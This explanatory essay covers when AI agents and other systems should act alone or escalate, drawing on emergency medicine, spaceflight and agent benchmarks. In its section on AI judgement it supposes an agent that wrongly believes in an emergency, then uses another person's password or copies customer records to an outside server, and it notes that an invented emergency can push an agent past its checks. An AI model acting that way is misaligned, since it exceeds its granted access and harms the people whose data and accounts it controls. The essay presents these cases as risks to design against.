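Most calls from paramedics to emergency doctors do not produce an order. In *On-Line Medical Direction*, Wuerz, Swope and colleagues had independent observers record these consultations. The doctors gave orders in 47 of 245 cases, or 19 per cent, and many of those orders were for treatments that the paramedics already had permission to give. If each call takes four minutes, the service spends about 21 minutes on calls for every order, and longer for every order that changes the treatment. Calls without an order can still be useful, since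 a doctor may prevent a mistake by agreeing with a cautious plan.

The 2020 article on medical control calls also cites a study in which paramedics gave 86 per cent of treatments under standing orders, with an overall error rate of 0.6 per cent. The remaining calls tend to be about harder questions, such as whether a patient who refuses treatment is fit to decide. This seems a sensible use of experts, and it implies that the share of useful calls should rise as standing orders replace routine calls.

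There is much less evidence about what happens to patients. The 2020 article reports that in cities, care under written protocols is at least as good as care directed by phone. A randomised trial from 2023, *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies*, compared remote doctors with doctors who travelled to the scene. Only 42 per cent of the 1,544 cases in the remote group involved any doctor, compared with 94 per cent of the 1,676 in the other group, but follow-up results after admission were similar. Patients in the remote group reached hospital about two minutes later. The trial did not test standing orders, but its results are consistent with a doctor making little difference in many cases. Where a doctor took part, the remote group received better treatment, so the expert still mattered in some cases.

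Much of the research on standing orders dates from the 1990s, and several studies compared periods before and after a change, so other changes may have affected their results. City ambulances are also close to a hospital, so a paramedic who is unsure can drive there, while a spacecraft has no equivalent option.

For novel faults, a more important limitation is that standing orders usually tell a paramedic what to do for a recognised condition. Designers can get round this by authorising actions that don't depend on a diagnosis. For example, a spacecraft might have permission to cut power to any one thruster if the spacecraft is turning faster than a set rate, whatever the cause. On Gemini 8, this permission would have covered a short circuit, a stuck valve or a software error.

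### When acting first makes sense

The case for acting is strong when harm will occur before an answer could arrive, the fault is growing, and the system has no holding state that will last. It is stronger if the expert could add little and the action is either reversible by the system or plainly less harmful than waiting. The table compares the two crews' situations with two earlier cases.

| | Gemini 8 after undocking | United 232 | F-35 before its second touch-and-go | Cruise car after the impact |
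|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Probably a few minutes | Unknown, but the crew feared the structure was failing | Unknown, but fuel set a limit | No known deadline while stopped |
| Holding state | None | None | Circling | Standing still |
| Proposed action | Use the re-entry thrusters | Steer by thrust and land | Touch the runway and take off again | Pull over |
| If the action is wrong | The mission ends early | The crew has no better option | The jet may be lost | The car may injure someone |
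| What experts could add | The faulty thruster's number, but there was no link | Very little | A notice about frozen sensors | A look at the camera images |

Gemini's crew had to act, and United's crew were right to act while they kept asking. The F-35 pilot had experts on the line and some time left, so asking another question was better than quickly making a second attempt. The case for acting was weakest for the Cruise car, because it could wait safely.

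A growing fault shortens the time available and can also increase the resources needed for the eventual repair. Stopping a spin of 300 degrees per second takes about ten times as much propellant as stopping one of 30, even if the faulty thruster is already off. If a system will probably have to act anyway, waiting for confirmation can use up the resources it needs to do so.

Designers also need to ask how long an action stays reversible. An agent can resume a paused payroll job an hour later without much harm, but if the pause lasts past payday, some employees may miss a rent payment. Such an action needs a time limit, after which the agent should undo it or get a person to approve it.

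### Why an AI system should not judge this alone

The fault that causes an emergency may also impair the system's ability to recognise one. The F-35's flight computer, for example, had full authority to switch to its ground control rules, and did so in flight because of false sensor readings. An AI agent can make a similar mistake if a clock is wrong or a monitoring program reports a break-in that never happened. Someone may also invent an emergency to get the agent to skip its usual checks.

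An agent that wrongly believes waiting will be disastrous can justify almost any action, because nearly every other harm looks small in comparison. If it thinks it is about to lose a million customer records, it might decide to use somebody else's password or copy the records to an outside server, and either step would be reasonable if the belief were true.

Even a fairly accurate agent will raise many false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an emergency, and the agent recognises 95 per cent of these but also mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary tasks for emergencies. In 100,000 tasks, it will act on 95 real emergencies and 999 false ones, so about 91 per cent of its emergency actions will be unnecessary.

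The agent's authority can still be worthwhile if unnecessary actions do little harm. If acting completely prevents the harm in a real emergency, the break-even point is

harm from an unnecessary action = 95/999 × harm prevented in a real emergency

An unnecessary action must therefore do less than about a tenth of the harm a necessary one prevents. Pausing a payment for an hour could easily meet this condition, but deleting a database that might be infected probably could not.

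Running many copies of the same agent makes this worse. Suppose 500 agents each manage one server, and all of them read the same false report of a break-in. Shutting down one server might be a sensible precaution, so no agent would find anything wrong with its own decision, but shutting down all 500 could stop the company from working.

Human crews also misjudge emergencies, as Armstrong and Scott did when they blamed the Agena. But a crew's mistake usually affects one vehicle, and crew members have years of training and share the danger. They can also notice when a reading makes no sense, such as an "on ground" signal during flight. An AI system may be able to do this too, but its designers should test for it before relying on it.

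### Limited standing authority

These objections are good reasons to limit an AI system's authority, but forbidding it to act at all would be a mistake, because a system that always waits will sometimes allow serious harm that it could easily have prevented. The alternative is to decide beforehand which actions it may take, starting with the ones that are easiest to undo.

Consider again the agent that finds wrong balances while it moves customer accounts to a new database. The company will start billing customers at 2 a.m., and the person in charge is asleep. An invented permission for this agent might read:

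| Part | Permission |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two separate checks find wrong balances, and billing starts within 15 minutes. |
| Contact | The agent must first message the account manager and the engineer on call. |
| Allowed | It may pause billing for up to six hours. |
| Forbidden | It may not change balances, delete data or give itself more access. |
| Shared limit | After three emergency pauses in an hour across the company, a person must approve any more. |
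| Record | It must save the readings, its reasons and the exact command before it acts. |
| Notice | It must immediately tell both people what it did and how to undo it. |

The trigger requires two checks based on different evidence, because one faulty program or damaged file could otherwise set off the procedure. The agent should write its record somewhere it cannot later edit, and send the notice by a route that does not depend on the failed database.

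The shared limit protects against many copies making the same mistake, but it may block justified actions if a real fault is widespread. The company can reduce this risk by calling an engineer immediately after the third pause, instead of waiting for a fourth agent to find out that it needs approval.

An agent that has acted alone can still escalate by notifying the engineer immediately. The engineer may know that the balances are correct and that the agent's reference file is old, in which case billing can resume after a few minutes. Ambulance services have a similar arrangement for review. Under San Francisco EMS Agency's *Physician On scene* (2026), paramedics who have concerns about instructions from a doctor at the scene should contact the base hospital and file an exception report. If the emergency is too urgent for them to reach the hospital or check the doctor's credentials, they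 should do what is best for the patient.

The main objection to a fixed list of permissions is that it will sometimes omit the action the system needs, especially when the fault is novel. For example, nobody had written a procedure for steering a DC-10 with its engines. American aviation rules let a captain break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, though the captain may have to explain the decision in writing afterwards. An AI system could have equally broad authority.

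That would be reasonable for a probe near Saturn, where a reply takes hours and a mistake endangers only the probe. It would be much harder to justify for an agent with access to a company's accounts, because someone can usually answer within minutes and the agent could harm many people. The company should accept that such an agent will occasionally fail to act during a real emergency. When its permissions run out, the agent should choose the least harmful holding state and keep trying to reach someone. The company can add permissions later if the records show that its judgement has been good.

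### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents on model behaviour both cover when an agent should stop and ask. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to reduce this delay, for example by finding a way to ask a question while continuing other work, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. But it asks for special caution just before a destructive action, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also wants Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency, and to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action of its own.

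OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, relies more on an agreement made in advance. The agent works within a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check with someone. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless a person renews its permission. OpenAI wants agents to prefer methods that are easy to reverse, such as backing up a folder before changing it, and to tell the user about side effects.

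Under either document, the agent in the billing example should ask before it deletes the old database. OpenAI's agreed scope is closer to standing authority, because a company can write down the permitted actions and check afterwards whether the agent kept to them. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. This is useful in situations nobody foresaw, but it depends on Claude's sense of urgency, which the fault may have distorted. Anthropic partly guards against this by telling Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. An agent that can't reach anyone can still apply that test, although it has to guess what those people would say.

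OpenAI's stopping time makes an agent that has been working alone stop, so its purpose is the opposite of a take-back time's. An agent could need both. If its permission expires while it is handling an emergency, it should already have a safe way to stop, since abandoning a half-finished repair may do more harm than the original fault.

Both companies give more guidance on pausing before a harmful action than on what an agent should do when nobody answers and pausing will cause permanent harm. A company that deploys an agent where this could happen has to write that guidance itself.

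## Testing an escalation scheme

To find out whether its permissions, deadlines and reporting format work together, an organisation has to test the whole escalation scheme, from the first odd reading to the result of the repair.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Of the cases where the system should have asked, the share where it did not |
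| Needless escalations | Of the cases it could have handled alone, the share where it asked anyway |
| Time to a holding state | From the first detectable sign of the fault to a stable hold |
| Time to a usable answer | From the request to advice the system can carry out |
| Critical facts delivered | Of the facts the expert needs, the share that reached the expert |
| Outcome against acting alone | Harm with the scheme, compared with harm when the system handles the same faults alone |

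The clock for the holding state should start at the first sign the system could have detected, because starting it at the alarm leaves out any delay in recognizing the fault. On EVA 23, the order to end the spacewalk came roughly 23 minutes after the first report of water, but 30 minutes after the carbon dioxide sensor failed.

Test results must include requests that never get an answer. If nine requests are each answered in ten minutes and a tenth is never answered, an average response time of ten minutes leaves out the worst case. The share of requests answered before the take-back time is more informative than this average.

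Human judges also have to decide when the system should have escalated to an expert. They should see only the information the system had at the time and should not know how the case ended. Otherwise they will tend to count a lucky guess as good judgement.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* combines missed and needless questions in one score, Ask-F1. Each of its tasks lacks several pieces of information, called blockers. Recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target one:

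Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent.

Reporting the rates of missed calls and needless calls separately is better than combining them in a single score, which gives both mistakes equal weight and depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a system misses a quarter of the cases that need an expert and calls one needlessly in a third of the others. If 40 of 100 test cases need an expert, 60 per cent of its calls are useful. If, in service, only one case in 100 needs an expert, about 2 per cent of its calls are useful.

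### Why operating records are too thin

Real faults would be the best test, but they are too rare. The space station averages 1.7 urgent diagnoses a year, so collecting 30 cases would take about 18 years. By then the crews, the software and much of the equipment would have changed.

Even 30 cases without a failure would prove little. Suppose the scheme fails in each case with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

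(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) derives in the same way. After 30 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. One failure in the 30 would raise that limit to about 15 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300 clean cases, which would take 176 years to collect at the space station's fault rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons calculate this limit instead of assuming a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

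Drills are much quicker to collect, but they are rarely independent. The same people often write them, run them in the same simulator and call the same experts. Suppose a company runs 30 drills, made up of ten slight variations on each of three faults. If its software responds to every variation of a fault in the same way, the company has really tested three cases. By the exact formula, three clean cases leave a possible failure rate of 63 per cent. A standard correction handles partial overlap:

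effective number of drills = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of drills in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0.5, the 30 drills count as about 5.5 independent drills, and the limit is roughly 42 per cent. A major change to the software also makes earlier drills weaker evidence.

Independent drills also don't help if they contain the wrong faults. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents trace errors in data to their source, compared its injected faults with natural ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between the two mixes of fault types was 1.0. The rule of three applies only to faults like those in the drills, so it can't give a failure rate for faults nobody has imagined.

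### Making drills less predictable

Drills can still expose weaknesses, as long as people don't know what is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator study by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots. All 18 Boeing 747 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented the way they had been in training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* that unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios prepare pilots better for unexpected situations in flight.

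People who know they are in a simulator are hard to surprise. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes a study that used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to try to surprise pilots. The researchers included extra scenarios of this kind because they expected it would be hard to surprise enough of them.

According to Wu, a simulated spaceflight fault is realistic if it affects a critical system, has no immediately clear cause, leaves little time to respond, and comes with imperfect initial information. Testers can create such faults without a script by having a program choose two component failures at random and inject them together. The testers then don't know what the symptoms will be either.

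The testers should also remove any trace of the injection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose software faults, did this with its test cases. It also notes that an older benchmark injects faults into only five services per system, so an agent that guesses among those five is right 20 per cent of the time.

The people and links in the scheme need testing too. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Google's annual disaster exercise, in which the organisers keep key staff, specialists and leaders from taking part. In one exercise, they simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near the company's headquarters and disconnecting the headquarters. Teams elsewhere had to take over, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that was also down.

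One company's emergency drills revealed problems that testing its servers alone would have missed. In one drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. At the next, more than 100 people found it, and the company learned that the line held only 40 callers. In a simulated power cut, staff needed diesel for the generators but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

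Such exercises are risky. Google's have caused accidental outages and lost revenue, so its teams review each test beforehand and prepare a way to reverse it. Running a test in an isolated copy of the system is safer, but the copy may differ from the real one.

A useful drill for an AI agent is to cut its link after it sends a request, then check whether it waits until its take-back time and stays within its permissions afterwards. A robotaxi company could send its remote assistants several hundred simulated requests at once while other staff call the emergency hotline.

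Drills should sometimes include an expert who is wrong. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician acted out scripted errors of judgement or lapses in professionalism in 13 simulations with 39 participants. Junior staff mostly challenged these indirectly. *Facing hierarchy* reports a similar simulation with eight trainee doctors, some of whom only repeated the clinical facts when their supervisor made a dangerous decision. A remote expert could easily miss such a mild objection.

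Testers should give an AI agent the same test, with advice that contradicts one of its readings. The agent passes if it points out the conflict before it acts. Testers should also include good advice, because otherwise an agent that rejects all advice would pass.

### Replaying past accidents

Real accidents provide faults that nobody designed as a test. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes how a crew on the way to Mars could respond, without live help, to a toxic ammonia alarm that occurred on the International Space Station. In the original event, the crew sheltered in the Russian segment. Restarting a unit cleared the alarm, and measurements showed no ammonia.

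In the Mars version, software sends the crew to a safe area and asks what they noticed. It then ranks three explanations: a real leak, a sensor or data error, and another cooling fault. If the crew noticed no sign of ammonia, the software treats a leak as less likely but doesn't rule it out. The crew must authorise any operational check.

This scenario illustrates a design. To turn it into a test, the testers would also have to run a version in which the leak is real, because otherwise software that always diagnosed a faulty sensor would pass. They would have to hide the outcome and release each reading only when it originally became available. A replay of the F-35 accident, for example, should not mention the temperature at Eielson unless somebody asks for it or the reporting format includes it.

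Testing a language model is harder because its training data may include the accident report. Changing the names, dates and equipment makes the accident harder to recognise, but testers should also ask the model whether it can identify the case.

### Comparing the scheme with acting alone

An escalation scheme can meet all its targets for speed and accuracy and still leave the outcome unchanged. The best test is to run the same kinds of faults with and without the expert. *Teleneonatal or routine resuscitation in extremely preterm infants* (Gentle, Trulove and colleagues, 2024) did this with trainee doctors and a simulated newborn. The study's main measure was how much of the time the baby went without chest compressions while its heart rate was below 60, which is much closer to harm than a rating of the video call would be.

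A fair comparison uses each type of fault as often with the remote expert as without. In *Telemedicine Consultation in Neonatal Resuscitation*, each participant led one simulation with a remote consultant and one without, in random order. But every simulation with the consultant used placental abruption, and every simulation without used shoulder dystocia. Although the researchers considered these emergencies similarly complex, a difference in results could still come from the emergency rather than the consultant.

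Surgical studies suggest that remote help matters most on tasks that people often get wrong alone. *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair* compared three groups of 15 operations each. Surgeons gave the local anaesthetic correctly in 27 per cent of cases without a mentor, 80 per cent with a mentor in the room and 93 per cent with a remote mentor. On most other steps, surgeons in all three groups were correct more than 85 per cent of the time.

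*Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery* found no clear benefit from a remote instructor. Gallbladder removals took an average of 1,510 seconds with local surgeons alone and 1,600 with an instructor. Errors averaged 0.92 without an instructor and 0.42 with one, but that difference could be due to chance. Both studies involved standard operations, so they provide little evidence about novel faults.

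### How *Act or Escalate?* tested language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models choose between acting and escalating. In the four main tasks, which came from records of human decisions, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

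Each prompt included a clue with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The table compares these thresholds with 75 per cent, the best threshold when an error is four times as bad as asking. The last column shows what that multiple would have to be to justify each model's actual threshold.

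| Model | Implicit threshold | Points from 75% | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | Over +25 | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | Over +25 | None |

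These prompts didn't specify how serious an error would be, so most of the thresholds would be reasonable for some task. But a company can't predict them. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points although they come from the same family, so replacing one model with another could greatly change how often the system calls for help.

The researchers then told two of the models that an error costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often they made the better choice:

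| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in the training examples.

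But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. It still chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time overall, because at extreme cost ratios the exact figure hardly affects which choice is correct. At a ratio of four, it was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. The training had taught it to apply the threshold rule, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. A novel fault doesn't come with a stated accuracy, so this result is encouraging only for systems that can get a good estimate elsewhere.

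### Tests of agents at work

Asking a model whether it would escalate can give a misleading result. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models whether to carry out proposed actions, such as deleting a file, or check with the user first, then had them do the same tasks with tools. All ten checked less often when they were doing the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to check in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a company should test its agent on real work.

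A scheme can also agree with human judges often and still miss important details. Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on whether certain words appeared in the scenario, and it matched the judges' labels more often than eight of the ten models did. But when a single important detail changed, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios. Drills should therefore include pairs of scenarios that differ in only one such detail.

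When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they were 97 to 100 per cent accurate. Designers therefore have good reason to write down standing authority and escalation triggers wherever they can foresee them.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one version of each task and refuse or ask about the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28 per cent. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after the agent had seen the evidence, so better detection alone would not fix them.

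In *HiL-Bench*, the agents had to find gaps in the information they were given as they worked through 300 programming and database tasks. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3 per cent, the best result of four models. No model solved more than 9.4 per cent of the programming tasks. Newer models may do better. Training helped a smaller model, which received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also improved the questions it asked on programming tasks, and vice versa.

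None of these benchmarks tests a fault with no known answer. Every blocker in *HiL-Bench* has a single registered answer, and Liu and colleagues planted each problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* rejected 56 candidate cases because they contained no evidence of the fault and 14 because the faulty part or its data was missing. Excluding these cases makes sense when the score depends on naming the cause, but it removes the cases most like a novel fault.

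*Diviner* (2026) comes closer because it reports on an AI agent that investigates real incidents in large computer systems. The agent found the exact cause in 45 per cent of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60 per cent. But a case could be scored only if human responders had reviewed it in enough detail, so the results probably leave out unsolved incidents.

Testers could include unsolved faults by scoring the agent's actions rather than its diagnosis. The agent should reach a holding state, report the facts it can't explain, ask for help and avoid claiming a cause without evidence. Scoring actions is useful even when the cause is known. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that saw a decisive error message but kept checking unrelated parts, and others that named the right cause but scored zero on evidence gathering.

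### Turning a solved fault into a procedure

Once an expert has solved a fault, the organisation can write a procedure so that the next system with that fault doesn't have to escalate it. The procedure should record the symptoms as they first appeared, including the misleading ones, and the test that identified the cause. It should also give the expected result of each step and specify when to stop.

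People then have to find the entry during the next call. Nobody on the F-35 call consulted the circular about frozen sensors, and Google's staff could not find their spending procedure. A title that names the cause is little use to someone who doesn't yet know it, so the organisation should index the entry by symptoms and conditions, such as "main-gear sensor code" and "extreme cold". Software can search for these terms and attach any matching entries to the report, so that the expert sees them too. To test this, the organisation can give the raw symptoms to someone who wasn't on the original call and time the search.

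But every added procedure increases the chance of a false match. Suppose each one has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeming to fit a given novel fault. With 100 procedures, the chance that at least one seems to fit is 39 per cent. With 500, it is 92 per cent. The system may then work through the wrong procedure, much as the EVA 23 team kept blaming the drink bag for the leak, and call for help too late.

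Deleting obsolete entries and merging similar ones reduces this risk. Each remaining procedure should also include a reading that would rule it out. General methods also help, but they aren't always enough. According to Defense Media Network, space station teams have troubleshooting procedures that apply to any anomaly, but sometimes exhaust them and have to improvise.

Once a fault has its own procedure, a drill that repeats the fault tests only whether the system can find that procedure. Testers should add a drill with the same alarm but a different cause, to check whether the system detects that the new procedure doesn't fit.
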